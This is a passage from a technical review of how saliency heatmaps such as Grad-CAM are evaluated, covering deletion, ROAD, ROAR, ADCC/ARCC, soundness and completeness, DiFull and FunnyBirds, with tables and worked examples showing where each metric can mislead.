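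Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images. They scored the heatmaps with ARCC, their own metric, which combines a pixel-removal test with rewards for small and self-consistent heatmaps. They applied each CAM method to the network's shallowest stage, with and without RefineCAM. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the images for ResNet18 and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that relates image patches by attention instead of convolution.

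| Method | ResNet18, original | ResNet18, refined | Swin-Tiny, original | Swin-Tiny, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 ± 0.29 | 0.51 ± 0.31 | 0.15 ± 0.22 | 0.07 ± 0.18 |
| LayerCAM | 0.52 ± 0.30 | 0.55 ± 0.31 | 0.30 ± 0.28 | 0.27 ± 0.30 |
| Score-CAM | 0.37 ± 0.27 | 0.54 ± 0.30 | 0.41 ± 0.31 | 0.50 ± 0.32 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.42 ± 0.30 | 0.57 ± 0.27 | 0.28 ± 0.28 | 0.09 ± 0.20 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 ± 0.33 | 0.44 ± 0.37 | 0.28 ± 0.28 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |

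With 1,000 images, the rise from 0.37 to 0.51 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18 is too large to be due to chance. But the spread between images is about twice as large as the gain, so the average is a poor guide to any one heatmap. LayerCAM, which already handles shallow layers, gains only 0.03. On ResNet18, VGG11 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, RefineCAM improved every method except Guided Grad-CAM.

On Swin-Tiny, all four methods that use gradients got worse, and only Score-CAM, which doesn't use them, improved. This may be because the gradient-based maps are poor at one of the deeper layers, since one bad map is enough to spoil the product. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks, probably because its map contains the same guided backpropagation pattern whichever layer it explains. RefineCAM multiplies this pattern by itself once for every additional layer, which leaves only the brightest edges.

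The baseline is also weak. People usually apply Grad-CAM++ to the last convolutional layer, so beating its map from the shallowest stage doesn't show that RefineCAM beats ordinary practice. Part of the gain also comes from the way ARCC rewards small heatmaps. When Domeniconi and colleagues replaced the product of $N$ maps with its $N$-th root, the geometric mean, the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.63 to 0.57, averaged over the four networks on 100 images. They suggest that the product filters out noise more effectively. But taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, and the pixel-removal part of ARCC depends only on that order. The whole difference of 0.06 must therefore come from the other two parts, which depend on how widely the warm colours spread and on whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image.

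### What smoothness costs

Detail and noise are hard to tell apart in a heatmap, so many methods smooth their results. FAME blurs its pixel map before displaying it, and the method in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) ends with a Gaussian filter. Averaging the gradients and enlarging the grid also smooth a Grad-CAM heatmap. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that smoothing reduces faithfulness, and they propose a way to measure both this loss and the gain in readability.

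Their measure of graininess is the expected frequency. A map that alternates between bright and dark every few pixels has a high spatial frequency, and a broad blob has a low one. If $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's variation at frequency $\omega$, the expected frequency is the average

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Their explanation gap measures the loss of faithfulness. It treats the smoothed explanation of a network $f$ as the gradient of a smoother function $\tilde f$, and adds up the squared difference between the two gradients over the data:

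$$\mathcal G=\int \big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\big\|^2dx$$

For most methods, $\tilde f$ can't be written down explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues instead use the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the plain pixel gradient and that of the explanation. They measured it on a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and on a copy trained with the ReLU's sharp corner replaced by a smooth curve. The values are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

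| Explanation | Frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Frequency, smooth curve | Gap, smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

In the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM lower the frequency by about a quarter and have the largest gaps. In the smooth network, the plain gradient is less grainy than any smoothed explanation of the ReLU network, and its gap is zero. This supports the view that the noise comes from the network's own sharp transitions. Someone who can train a new network can therefore make its explanations more readable without smoothing them afterwards.

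On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's gap was 0.130 and SmoothGrad's was 0.017. (The expected frequency printed for Grad-CAM, 1.133, would make it far grainier than the plain gradient at 0.263. It is probably a misprint for 0.133, which fits the stated gap.)

These figures measure how much fine structure an explanation adds or removes, which is narrower than the word "faithfulness" suggests. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, although it misses every saturated feature. The substitute measure also ignores position. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a gradient map moved to the wrong side of the photograph would still have a gap of practically zero.

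Grad-CAM's large gap on ResNet-50 is also consistent with CAM's proof for GAP networks, because the proof applies to the 49 cells of the grid, not to the pixels within them.

When a method produces pixel-level detail, the amount of blur can change what a reader concludes. In one example in *FAME*, a lightly blurred map of a face is speckled but strongest around the tip of the nose and the mouth, while the most heavily blurred map highlights almost the whole face. Drawing a CAM method's grid cells as plain squares would avoid suggesting detail finer than the grid. Each value would still appear over the patch beneath its cell, so a user who needs to know whether a small mark in the photograph matters has to alter the mark and run the network again.

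## Testing heatmaps by hiding or revealing pixels

If a network used part of an image to compute a class score, hiding that part should lower the score. Hiding the areas that are warm in a faithful heatmap should then lower the score more than hiding the cold ones. Most tests of faithfulness rely on this idea, but they differ in how they hide pixels and what they measure afterwards. These choices can make a heatmap look more or less faithful than it is.

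### Comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM by comparing its heatmaps with occlusion maps, which show how far the class score falls when each patch of the image is covered. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if both rank the locations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average over 2,510 images from Pascal VOC 2007 was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM raised the correlation by only 0.007, to 0.261.

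Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, but 0.254 is weak agreement. If the coefficient is Spearman's, the usual choice, and the values are roughly normally distributed, the two maps agree on which of two random locations matters more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grad-CAM's lead over CAM is also hard to interpret, because CAM needs a rebuilt network, which may partly explain its lower score.

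Some of the disagreement may come from faults in the occlusion maps. Like Ablation-CAM, they assign no importance to redundant evidence, such as a cat's two ears when the network needs only one. They also depend on the size and colour of the patch. A low correlation between the two maps therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply the image by its heatmap, so that the warm areas keep their brightness and the cold ones turn black. Let $Y_i$ be the network's confidence in the predicted class for the full image $i$, and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked image. Over $N$ images, their two main measures are

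$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

$$\text{Increase in Confidence}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\,O_i>Y_i\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. A good map should have a low Average Drop and a high Increase in Confidence. (In the formula that Domeniconi and colleagues print, the denominator is the masked confidence, so the same fall would count as 100% and a fall to 0.1 as 700%. This is probably a misprint, since their combined scores need a drop between 0 and 1.)

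Average Drop and Increase in Confidence can rank methods differently because Average Drop counts every rise in confidence as zero. Suppose one method's maps lower the network's confidence by 10% on every image. Its Average Drop is 10 and its Increase in Confidence is 0. Another method's maps raise confidence on half the images and lower it by 40% on the rest, so its Average Drop is 20 and its Increase in Confidence is 50. The first method does better on Average Drop and the second on Increase in Confidence.

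This happened in two of the seven comparisons that Chattopadhyay and colleagues report. They tested C3D, a convolutional network for video, on 3,000 sports clips. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Data and network | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 82.86 | 62.75 | 3.16 | 8.24 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 46.56 | 36.84 | 13.42 | 17.05 |
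| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30.36 | 28.90 | 22.11 | 22.16 |
| Pascal VOC, AlexNet | 45.82 | 29.16 | 14.38 | 19.76 |
| Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | 28.54 | 19.53 | 21.43 | 18.96 |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 20.86 | 16.19 | 21.99 | 19.52 |
| Sports videos, C3D | 95.26 | 59.79 | 0.84 | 6.68 |

On both image datasets, Average Drop is lower for the more accurate networks, whichever method made the heatmaps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest using this pattern to find networks that generalize well. The pattern is a drawback for judging heatmaps, because it means Average Drop partly measures how well a network handles darkened pictures. An Average Drop of 30 on one network and 45 on another is therefore weak evidence about which heatmaps are better.

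The video result shows how strongly the size of the highlighted area can affect the score. In one clip of indoor football, Grad-CAM highlighted only parts of a player's body, while Grad-CAM++ highlighted the whole pitch, with the two players brightest. A few body parts surrounded by black give the network little information, even if those parts raised the original score most. A 95% drop can therefore mean that the maps are wrong or only that they highlight a small area.

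The extreme case is a map with the value 1 everywhere. Multiplying the image by this map leaves it unchanged, so the Average Drop is 0, the best possible score, even though the map explains nothing. Increase in Confidence correctly gives the map the worst possible score, also 0, because the confidence never rises.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A fairer comparison hides the same number of pixels for every method. The deletion test removes pixels from the most to the least important, according to the heatmap, and tracks the probability of the class. If $p^c(q)$ is the probability after removing the top share $q$ of the pixels, the score is the area under the curve:

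$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 p^c(q)\,dq$$

In the deletion test, removing the pixels that a faithful map ranks highest should make the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Take an image with four equal parts. Removing them in one heatmap's order lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.26. Removing the parts in the opposite order might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, with an area of 0.69. The first order is better. A map of ones no longer has an advantage because it doesn't rank the pixels.

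However, the test uses only the order of the pixels. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two maps that assign the values (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) to the same three features. Only the second map attributes almost everything to the third feature, yet both have the same deletion score.

Deletion also gives correct maps poor scores when the evidence is redundant. For the X-ray network of Zech and colleagues, removing the metal token first would be correct, but the probability would hardly change until much of the image was gone. The same map would probably score well on insertion, because the token alone might be enough to raise the probability.

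The more basic problem is that images with missing pixels are unlike the training images. Li and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed 70% of the pixels from every image, in a circle around the centre, where the object usually is. The original network classified only 24% of these images correctly, while a network trained on images with the same circle missing reached 60% (66% in the chart's caption). The remaining pixels therefore held far more information about the class than the original network's accuracy suggested. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images, but someone using a deletion test would attribute all of it to the missing pixels.

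### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to avoid this problem. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019. The test removes the top share $q$ of pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network $f_q$ on the altered training images and measures

$$\text{ROAR}(q)=\text{accuracy of } f_q \text{ on the altered test images}$$

The new network has learned to deal with missing pixels, so low accuracy should mean that the heatmaps found the informative ones.

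But the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. In a second version of the experiment, Li and colleagues removed the centre and also a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the label. The retrained network reached 88%, compared with 60% when they removed only the circle, because it could infer the label from the position of the edge gap. Similarly, if a heatmap method always marks the outline of the animal, removing the marked pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole in every cat picture. The retrained network can learn to recognize the hole, and an accurate heatmap would then get a poor ROAR score.

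In another experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues blacked out only 5% of each training image, near the edge, again in a position that depended on the class. A small ResNet trained on these images classified only 32% of normal test images correctly, compared with 89% for one trained on the normal images. It had learned to rely on the black patches, even though the objects were nearly intact and it could have learned to recognize them. Both experiments used masks designed to leak the label, so they show that ROAR can fail but don't measure how often it fails with real heatmaps.

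Even without leaks, ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network recognizes cats only by their ears, and its heatmaps correctly mark the ears. ROAR removes the ears and trains a new network, which can learn to use the tail instead and may reach the same accuracy. The heatmaps would then get a bad score even though they correctly explain the original network. ROAR measures how much of the information in the dataset the heatmaps cover, which is useful to know but depends on the data as much as on the network.

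### Filling in the removed pixels

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", keeps the original network and changes how the pixels disappear. It fills each removed area with values that blend into the surroundings, plus some noise, which makes the outline of the mask harder to detect. It also removes pixels in both orders. Let $X^{\text{least}}_q$ be the image without the least important share $q$ of its pixels, and $X^{\text{most}}_q$ the image without the most important share. In the version that Domeniconi and colleagues use, the score is

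$$\text{ROAD}=\frac14\sum_{q\in\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\}}\Big[p^c\big(X^{\text{least}}_q\big)-p^c\big(X^{\text{most}}_q\big)\Big]$$

For a good map, removing the least important pixels should barely lower the network's predicted probability and removing the most important ones should lower it a lot, so the score, which is the difference between the two resulting probabilities, should be high. Taking the difference also cancels some of the drop that any alteration causes. If the filled-in images are equally strange in both removal orders, both probabilities fall and the score stays low unless the map's ranking is informative.

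Filling in removed pixels can restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. For example, a small patch of fur surrounded by more fur may be filled in with fur again. Filling in also works less well when 80% of the pixels are gone, because little of the image is left to blend into.

Like deletion, ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues demonstrate this by replacing every value in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap with its eighth root. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.75 and a value of 0.01 becomes 0.56, so areas that looked almost cold now look warm. The original and altered maps both had a ROAD score of 0.71, although a reader would draw very different conclusions from them.

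### Combining several scores

A map that fools one measure may fail another, so researchers have combined them. ADCC brings together Average Drop (as a fraction, $d$) and two other quantities. Complexity, $s$, is the average value of the heatmap after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, so it is low for maps with small warm areas. Coherency, $r$, measures self-consistency. To compute it, one multiplies the image by its heatmap, runs the explanation method again on the result and takes the correlation between the old map and the new one. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and drop reversed so that higher is better:

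$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1r+\dfrac1{1-s}+\dfrac1{1-d}}$$

For a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and a drop of 0.2, this is

$$\frac{3}{1.11+1.43+1.25}\approx 0.79$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low. The map of ones has a perfect Average Drop, but its complexity is practically 1, so its ADCC is practically 0.

Domeniconi and colleagues found a simple map that gets past all three parts. It has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, which keep the rescaling from changing the rest. The complexity is 0.5. Multiplying by this map halves the brightness of the image, which usually costs the network little. (Buono and colleagues found that scores level off well before full brightness.) If the method always returns the same map, the coherency is 1. With a drop of 0.1, the ADCC is

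$$\frac{3}{1+2+1.11}\approx 0.73$$

This is close to the 0.79 of the realistic example, for a map that contains no information about the image.

They tested this map alongside a map of ones and a map of random values, using 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. The half-value map did about as well as real CAM methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. All three trivial maps scored low on ROAD, as expected, because a flat or random map gives no useful order in which to remove pixels.

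Their own metric, ARCC, therefore replaces the Average Drop part of ADCC with ROAD:

$$\text{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1r+\dfrac1{1-s}+\dfrac1{\text{ROAD}}}$$

If the half-value map has a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC is only 0.06. ARCC also depends on a map's values through complexity and coherency. In the eighth-root example, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 while ROAD didn't change.

ARCC is harder to game than ADCC, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is faithful. Two of its three parts, coherency and complexity, don't measure whether the network used the marked pixels. The complexity part favors small heatmaps, even when the evidence fills most of the image. For the X-ray network of Zech and colleagues, about 36 of the 49 cells were informative. A heatmap that marked all of them at full strength would have a complexity of 0.73, so its ARCC could not exceed 0.53 even with perfect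 coherency and a ROAD score of 1. A heatmap that marked only the metal token could score higher while leaving out most of the evidence.

Coherency is also easy to satisfy, since any method that ignores the image does so perfectly. A new method should at least beat a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, which isn't one of the three trivial maps and would be a harder test. The blob has a small area and perfect coherency, and it might also get a fair ROAD score because the objects in ImageNet photographs are often near the centre.

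### Soundness and completeness

A single score mixes false marks with omissions, so Li and colleagues measure the two errors separately. Let $A$ be the set of pixels with a positive value in the heatmap and $I$ the set of pixels that carry information for the network. Write $\eta$ for a pixel's value in the heatmap and $\varphi$ for the amount of information it carries. Then

$$\text{soundness}=\frac{\sum_{A\cap I}\eta}{\sum_{A}\eta},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_{A\cap I}\varphi}{\sum_{I}\varphi}$$

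Soundness is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls on informative pixels. Completeness is the share of the information that the heatmap covers. Other papers use "completeness" to mean conservation, which is a different property. Suppose a heatmap gives 5 points to a cat's ears, 3 to its tail and 2 to the grass, while the network gets 4 units of information from the ears, 2 from the tail and 4 from the whiskers. The soundness is 8/10, because the grass is uninformative, and the completeness is 6/10, because the heatmap misses the whiskers.

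Nobody knows $I$ or $\varphi$ for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate both measures from the network's accuracy on altered images. They assume that if one set of pixels gives lower accuracy than another, it contains less information.

To estimate soundness, they reveal pixels in batches, from the highest heatmap value down, until the network reaches a chosen accuracy. A batch that doesn't raise the accuracy counts as uninformative. If three batches hold 4, 3 and 3 points of the heatmap's total value and only the second fails to raise the accuracy, the soundness is 7/10. For completeness, they remove every pixel above a chosen heatmap value and record the fall in accuracy, so they can compare methods without knowing the exact share. In both tests, they fill in the missing pixels much as ROAD does.

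Unlike deletion, which removes features by rank, the completeness test removes them by value. The maps (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) rank their features in the same order. But if we divide each map by its highest value and remove every feature above 0.5, the first loses two features and the second loses one, so the completeness test can distinguish them.

Li and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 by altering heatmaps from Grad-CAM and two other methods in ways that changed the pixels' values considerably but hardly changed their ranking. They then measured the distance between the test curves for the original and altered maps. The average distance between the closest curves was 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, but only 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD. This confirms that the new tests respond to values and the older ones don't. It doesn't show that the new tests respond correctly,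 and the alterations were designed to produce this kind of difference.

The soundness estimate is also less reliable when features work together. If a beak and a wing count only in combination, revealing the beak first won't raise the accuracy, so the estimate counts the beak as a mistake. It does the same with redundant evidence, such as a second ear revealed when the first is already visible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel's contribution depends on which others are present, and reveal pixels in batches to reduce the bias. Both measures describe a method's average behaviour over a dataset, so they can't show whether the heatmap for a particular X-ray is sound.

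A heatmap that assigns 1 to every pixel gets the best possible completeness score, because every pixel is removed at any threshold below 1, even though the map doesn't distinguish between pixels. The soundness test is therefore also needed to detect such maps.

### How far the tests disagree

Li and colleagues compared six methods on soundness and completeness, and none was best on both. Grad-CAM was among the better methods for soundness. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the image region that most affects the prediction, did especially well on completeness. They recommend a method with high completeness for clinical work, where missing a relevant feature is dangerous, and one with high soundness where false marks do more harm.

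They also tested three ways of averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of an image. All three improved soundness, but only SmoothGrad improved completeness. ROAD and deletion showed no clear benefit. A researcher who used only one metric could therefore have concluded that the averaging was a clear success or that it achieved nothing, depending on whether that metric was soundness or deletion.

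Published comparisons of CAM methods disagree in the same way, as the results for Fusion-CAM showed. Buono and colleagues report insertion and infidelity scores for seven methods on VGG-16, from Grad-CAM to Expected Grad-CAM. If we rank the methods by each score, the correlation between the two rankings is exactly 0, so knowing a method's rank on one score tells us almost nothing about its rank on the other. Expected Grad-CAM comes first on both, but HiResCAM is second on infidelity and sixth on insertion, while Integrated Grad-CAM is third on insertion and last on infidelity. Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, and infidelity depends on the scale of the maps as well as their pattern.

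Some of these tests are less reliable than others. Average Drop is among the most common measures in papers on CAM methods, but it agreed least with the correct answers on images where Domeniconi and colleagues knew which pixels mattered. Reporting more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. Average Drop and Increase in Confidence both depend on how the network responds to the same darkened image, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

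### An application: recognizing hand signs

Researchers also use these tests to argue that a network relies on the right part of an image. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognize the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet. To check whether it relied on the hand or the background, they used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps, deletion and insertion tests, and a test that randomizes the network's weights to see whether the maps change. They conclude that the network's predictions depend on the signing hand.

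The example heatmaps fit that conclusion. Ahmed and Syfullah show one image from each of the four classes the network recognized best and the four it recognized worst. The map peaked on the hand in all eight images, even those with brightly coloured lockers or a whiteboard covered in Bangla letters in the background.

The network's design makes it hard to choose between sharp and broad maps, though. Its last feature maps feed into both average pooling and max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each map. Max pooling therefore gives a gradient to only one cell per channel. Grad-CAM averages that gradient over all 196 positions and applies it to the whole feature map, so evidence from one fingertip can spread across the hand. Average Drop would tend to favour the broader map because it leaves more of the hand visible, so a low drop wouldn't show that the network used the whole area.

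Hiding pixels also can't separate two cues in the same place. On the usual data split, with the same people in the training and test images, the network was 96.37% accurate. When Ahmed and Syfullah retrained it without 6 of the 36 signers and tested it on those six, accuracy fell to 85.18%. They attribute the gap to the network recognizing familiar signers, for example by the shape of their hands or their habits in forming a sign. Because these cues are also on the hand, a heatmap centred there would pass a deletion test whether the network had learned the sign or the signer. Only the test on new people revealed the difference.

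## Testing heatmaps against known answers

Deletion, ROAD and similar tests are used to infer which pixels mattered from how the network's output changes when the image is altered. Comparing the heatmap with an answer known in advance is more direct, but it is hard to find cases where anyone knows what a network used.

### Boxes drawn by people

The oldest reference answers are annotators' outlines of objects. For the ImageNet localization task, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel whose heatmap value was at least 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. An image counts as correct if the network names the right class and the box has an IoU of at least 50% with the annotator's box. When only the network's top guess counted, the error on VGG-16 was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. When any of the top five guesses could count, CAM had the lower error,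 at 45.14% compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

These errors include misclassified images, and CAM's rebuilt network misclassifies more images than the network Grad-CAM uses (33.40% against 30.38%). Among correctly classified images, the box was good enough in 62.5% of cases for Grad-CAM and 64.3% for CAM. Grad-CAM's small overall lead therefore comes from the more accurate classifier, not from better heatmaps.

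The pointing game uses only the hottest pixel of the heatmap, which scores a hit if it lies on an object of the named class. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules so that a method could also reject a class. They made heatmaps for the network's five most likely classes and counted a map whose peak stayed below a threshold as a hit if the class was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method that passes probabilities down through the network. c-MWP tended to highlight arbitrary regions for absent classes, so some of Grad-CAM's lead probably comes from rejecting those classes, which is useful but different from pointing at the right place.

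None of these scores measures whether a heatmap shows what the network used to make its prediction. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap marks the water and is scored as a miss in the pointing game.

Applied papers still often rely on the heatmap's position. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, take Grad-CAM maps centred on diseased leaf patches as evidence that their crop disease classifier doesn't depend on the background. That inference assumes Grad-CAM is faithful on their network, which the position of the maps can't establish.

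A heatmap can highlight the right object and still reveal little about the network's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, and the map did still locate the dog correctly. It may also be faithful to the raw boxer score, which can still depend on the dog's features when the airliner score is much higher. But a viewer couldn't tell from the map that the network now gave "boxer" almost no probability.

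### Grids of photographs

One way to get a more reliable answer is to put several photographs together. In the grid pointing game, four photographs of different classes form a 2 by 2 grid, and the score is the share of the heatmap's positive values that falls in the tile showing the explained class:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{target tile}}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the value at pixel $p$ if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. A flat map scores 25%. Each tile contains a whole photograph, so a map can mark the water around the boat without lowering its score.

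The answer still isn't certain, because the network processes the whole grid and can find evidence for a class in any tile. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, give the example of a grid with two breeds of dog. The network classifies each photograph correctly with at least 99% confidence when shown alone, but in the grid, features of one dog raise the score of the other breed. The test then penalizes a heatmap that correctly marks both dogs.

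Their stricter test, DiFull, changes the network so that this can't happen. It runs the convolutional layers on each tile separately and gives each tile its own copy of the classification layers. The score for the top left tile then can't depend on any pixel in the other three, so any nonzero heatmap value in those tiles is an error. To make the test harder, Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right tiles.

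A small example shows why this catches Grad-CAM. Suppose each tile has one position in the feature map, and a channel that detects dogs responds with 4 in the top left and bottom right. The score uses only the top left response. The responses, gradients and resulting maps are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Grad-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad \text{HiResCAM: }\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

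Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1/4 and applies this weight to both dogs, so it scores 50%. HiResCAM scores 100%.

Experiments support this. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 heatmaps per method on VGG11 and ResNet18, and repeated the tests on deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all did worse on DiFull than on the ordinary grid because they marked both copies of the repeated class. LayerCAM avoided this problem. Gradient times activation, which is HiResCAM's formula at that layer, was nearly perfect on DiFull and about as good as Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. These results match those from the network that couldn't use the bottom of the image.

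The comparison also depends on the layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of the network, while integrated gradients usually explains everything from the pixels up, which is harder. On the ordinary grid, Grad-CAM was far better than integrated gradients when each method explained its usual layer, but the difference nearly vanished when both explained the last convolutional layer. Blurring the pixel-level maps had a similar effect. On VGG19, with images of 448 by 448 pixels, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM after a blur 257 pixels wide. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.3 to 0.78. A good part of Grad-CAM's advantage in localization may therefore come from its smoothness.

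DiFull can prove that a heatmap is wrong but not that it is right because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't check the values inside the target tile. A method that coloured the whole tile evenly would get a perfect score. DiFull's rebuilt networks also differ from an ordinary ResNet, which averages over all positions. In an ordinary ResNet, both dogs would raise the score, so a map that marks both would be correct. But the failure carries over to networks whose later layers treat positions differently, such as VGG-16 with its fully connected layers.

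### Birds with removable parts

Checking a heatmap's values within an object requires knowing how much each part contributed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, for this purpose. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, with each part chosen from a few designs. The software can redraw any picture without one of the parts.

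Removing a part doesn't make the image unfamiliar to the model, because half of the training images had a random number of parts removed. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of those species equal probability. This training largely avoids the main weakness of deletion tests.

Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and record how far the class score falls. They then add up the heatmap's values within each part and compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the score drops. Their single-deletion score is $\frac12+\frac{\rho}{2}$, averaged over the 500 test images, so a random ranking scores 0.5. They also check whether the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether heatmaps for different species highlight the right parts. The overall score combines all of these.

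The table converts the single-deletion scores back into correlations. RISE is a method that weights random masks by the score of the masked image.

| Method | Overall, VGG16 | Rank correlation, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Rank correlation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
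| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

On VGG16, Grad-CAM did as well as any method in the table, and keeping only the parts it marked preserved the prediction for 97% of the images. On ResNet-50 this fell to 74%, and its ranking of the parts was barely better than chance. This happened even though ResNet-50 is a GAP network, where Grad-CAM divides the score exactly among the cells of the grid. That division doesn't have to match the effects of removing parts, because a cell over the wing can hold evidence from the beak and the parts are small compared with the cells. But the coarse grid can't be the whole explanation, since integrated gradients works on single pixels and reached only 0.18.

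The reference answer may also be flawed. Measuring one part at a time assumes that the network processes the parts independently, which Hesse and colleagues say need not be true. Redundant parts, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species, would both rank as unimportant. The best correlation across all 24 combinations of network and method they tested was only 0.58. They suggest that either the methods rank parts poorly or a single importance map is too simple a summary of the network.

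Small differences between overall scores mean little. Training the same network twice changed the scores by up to 0.039, so Grad-CAM's lead of 0.01 over integrated gradients on VGG16 is within the variation between training runs. Larger differences can also reverse between studies. Haddad and colleagues, who tested SLOC on the same dataset, found Grad-CAM ahead of integrated gradients, the opposite order from the ResNet-50 results here. The network or the implementation may explain the reversal.

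FunnyBirds images are much simpler than photographs because the birds have clearly separate parts and the background contains no information about the species. Removing a background object almost never lowered the class score by 5% or more. A classifier trained on photographs can use textures, scenes and other cues that don't correspond to removable parts. A method that fails on FunnyBirds has a problem worth investigating, but success there is weaker evidence that the method works on photographs.

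### Shapes on shared backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues used known answers to test the metrics themselves. Each image shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded picture from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position vary at random. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that don't appear in training, so the background can't help predict the class. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, so they must have used the shapes. The reference answer for each image is a mask of the shape.

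Domeniconi and colleagues made heatmaps with five CAM methods and five other attribution methods on four networks, and measured how similar each was to the mask. They then computed how well each faithfulness metric agreed with this similarity. On the shapes, their own metric ARCC had the highest correlation. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, with its overall score as the reference, and there ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets. (The text describes the correlations as Pearson's, but the figure caption calls them Spearman's.)

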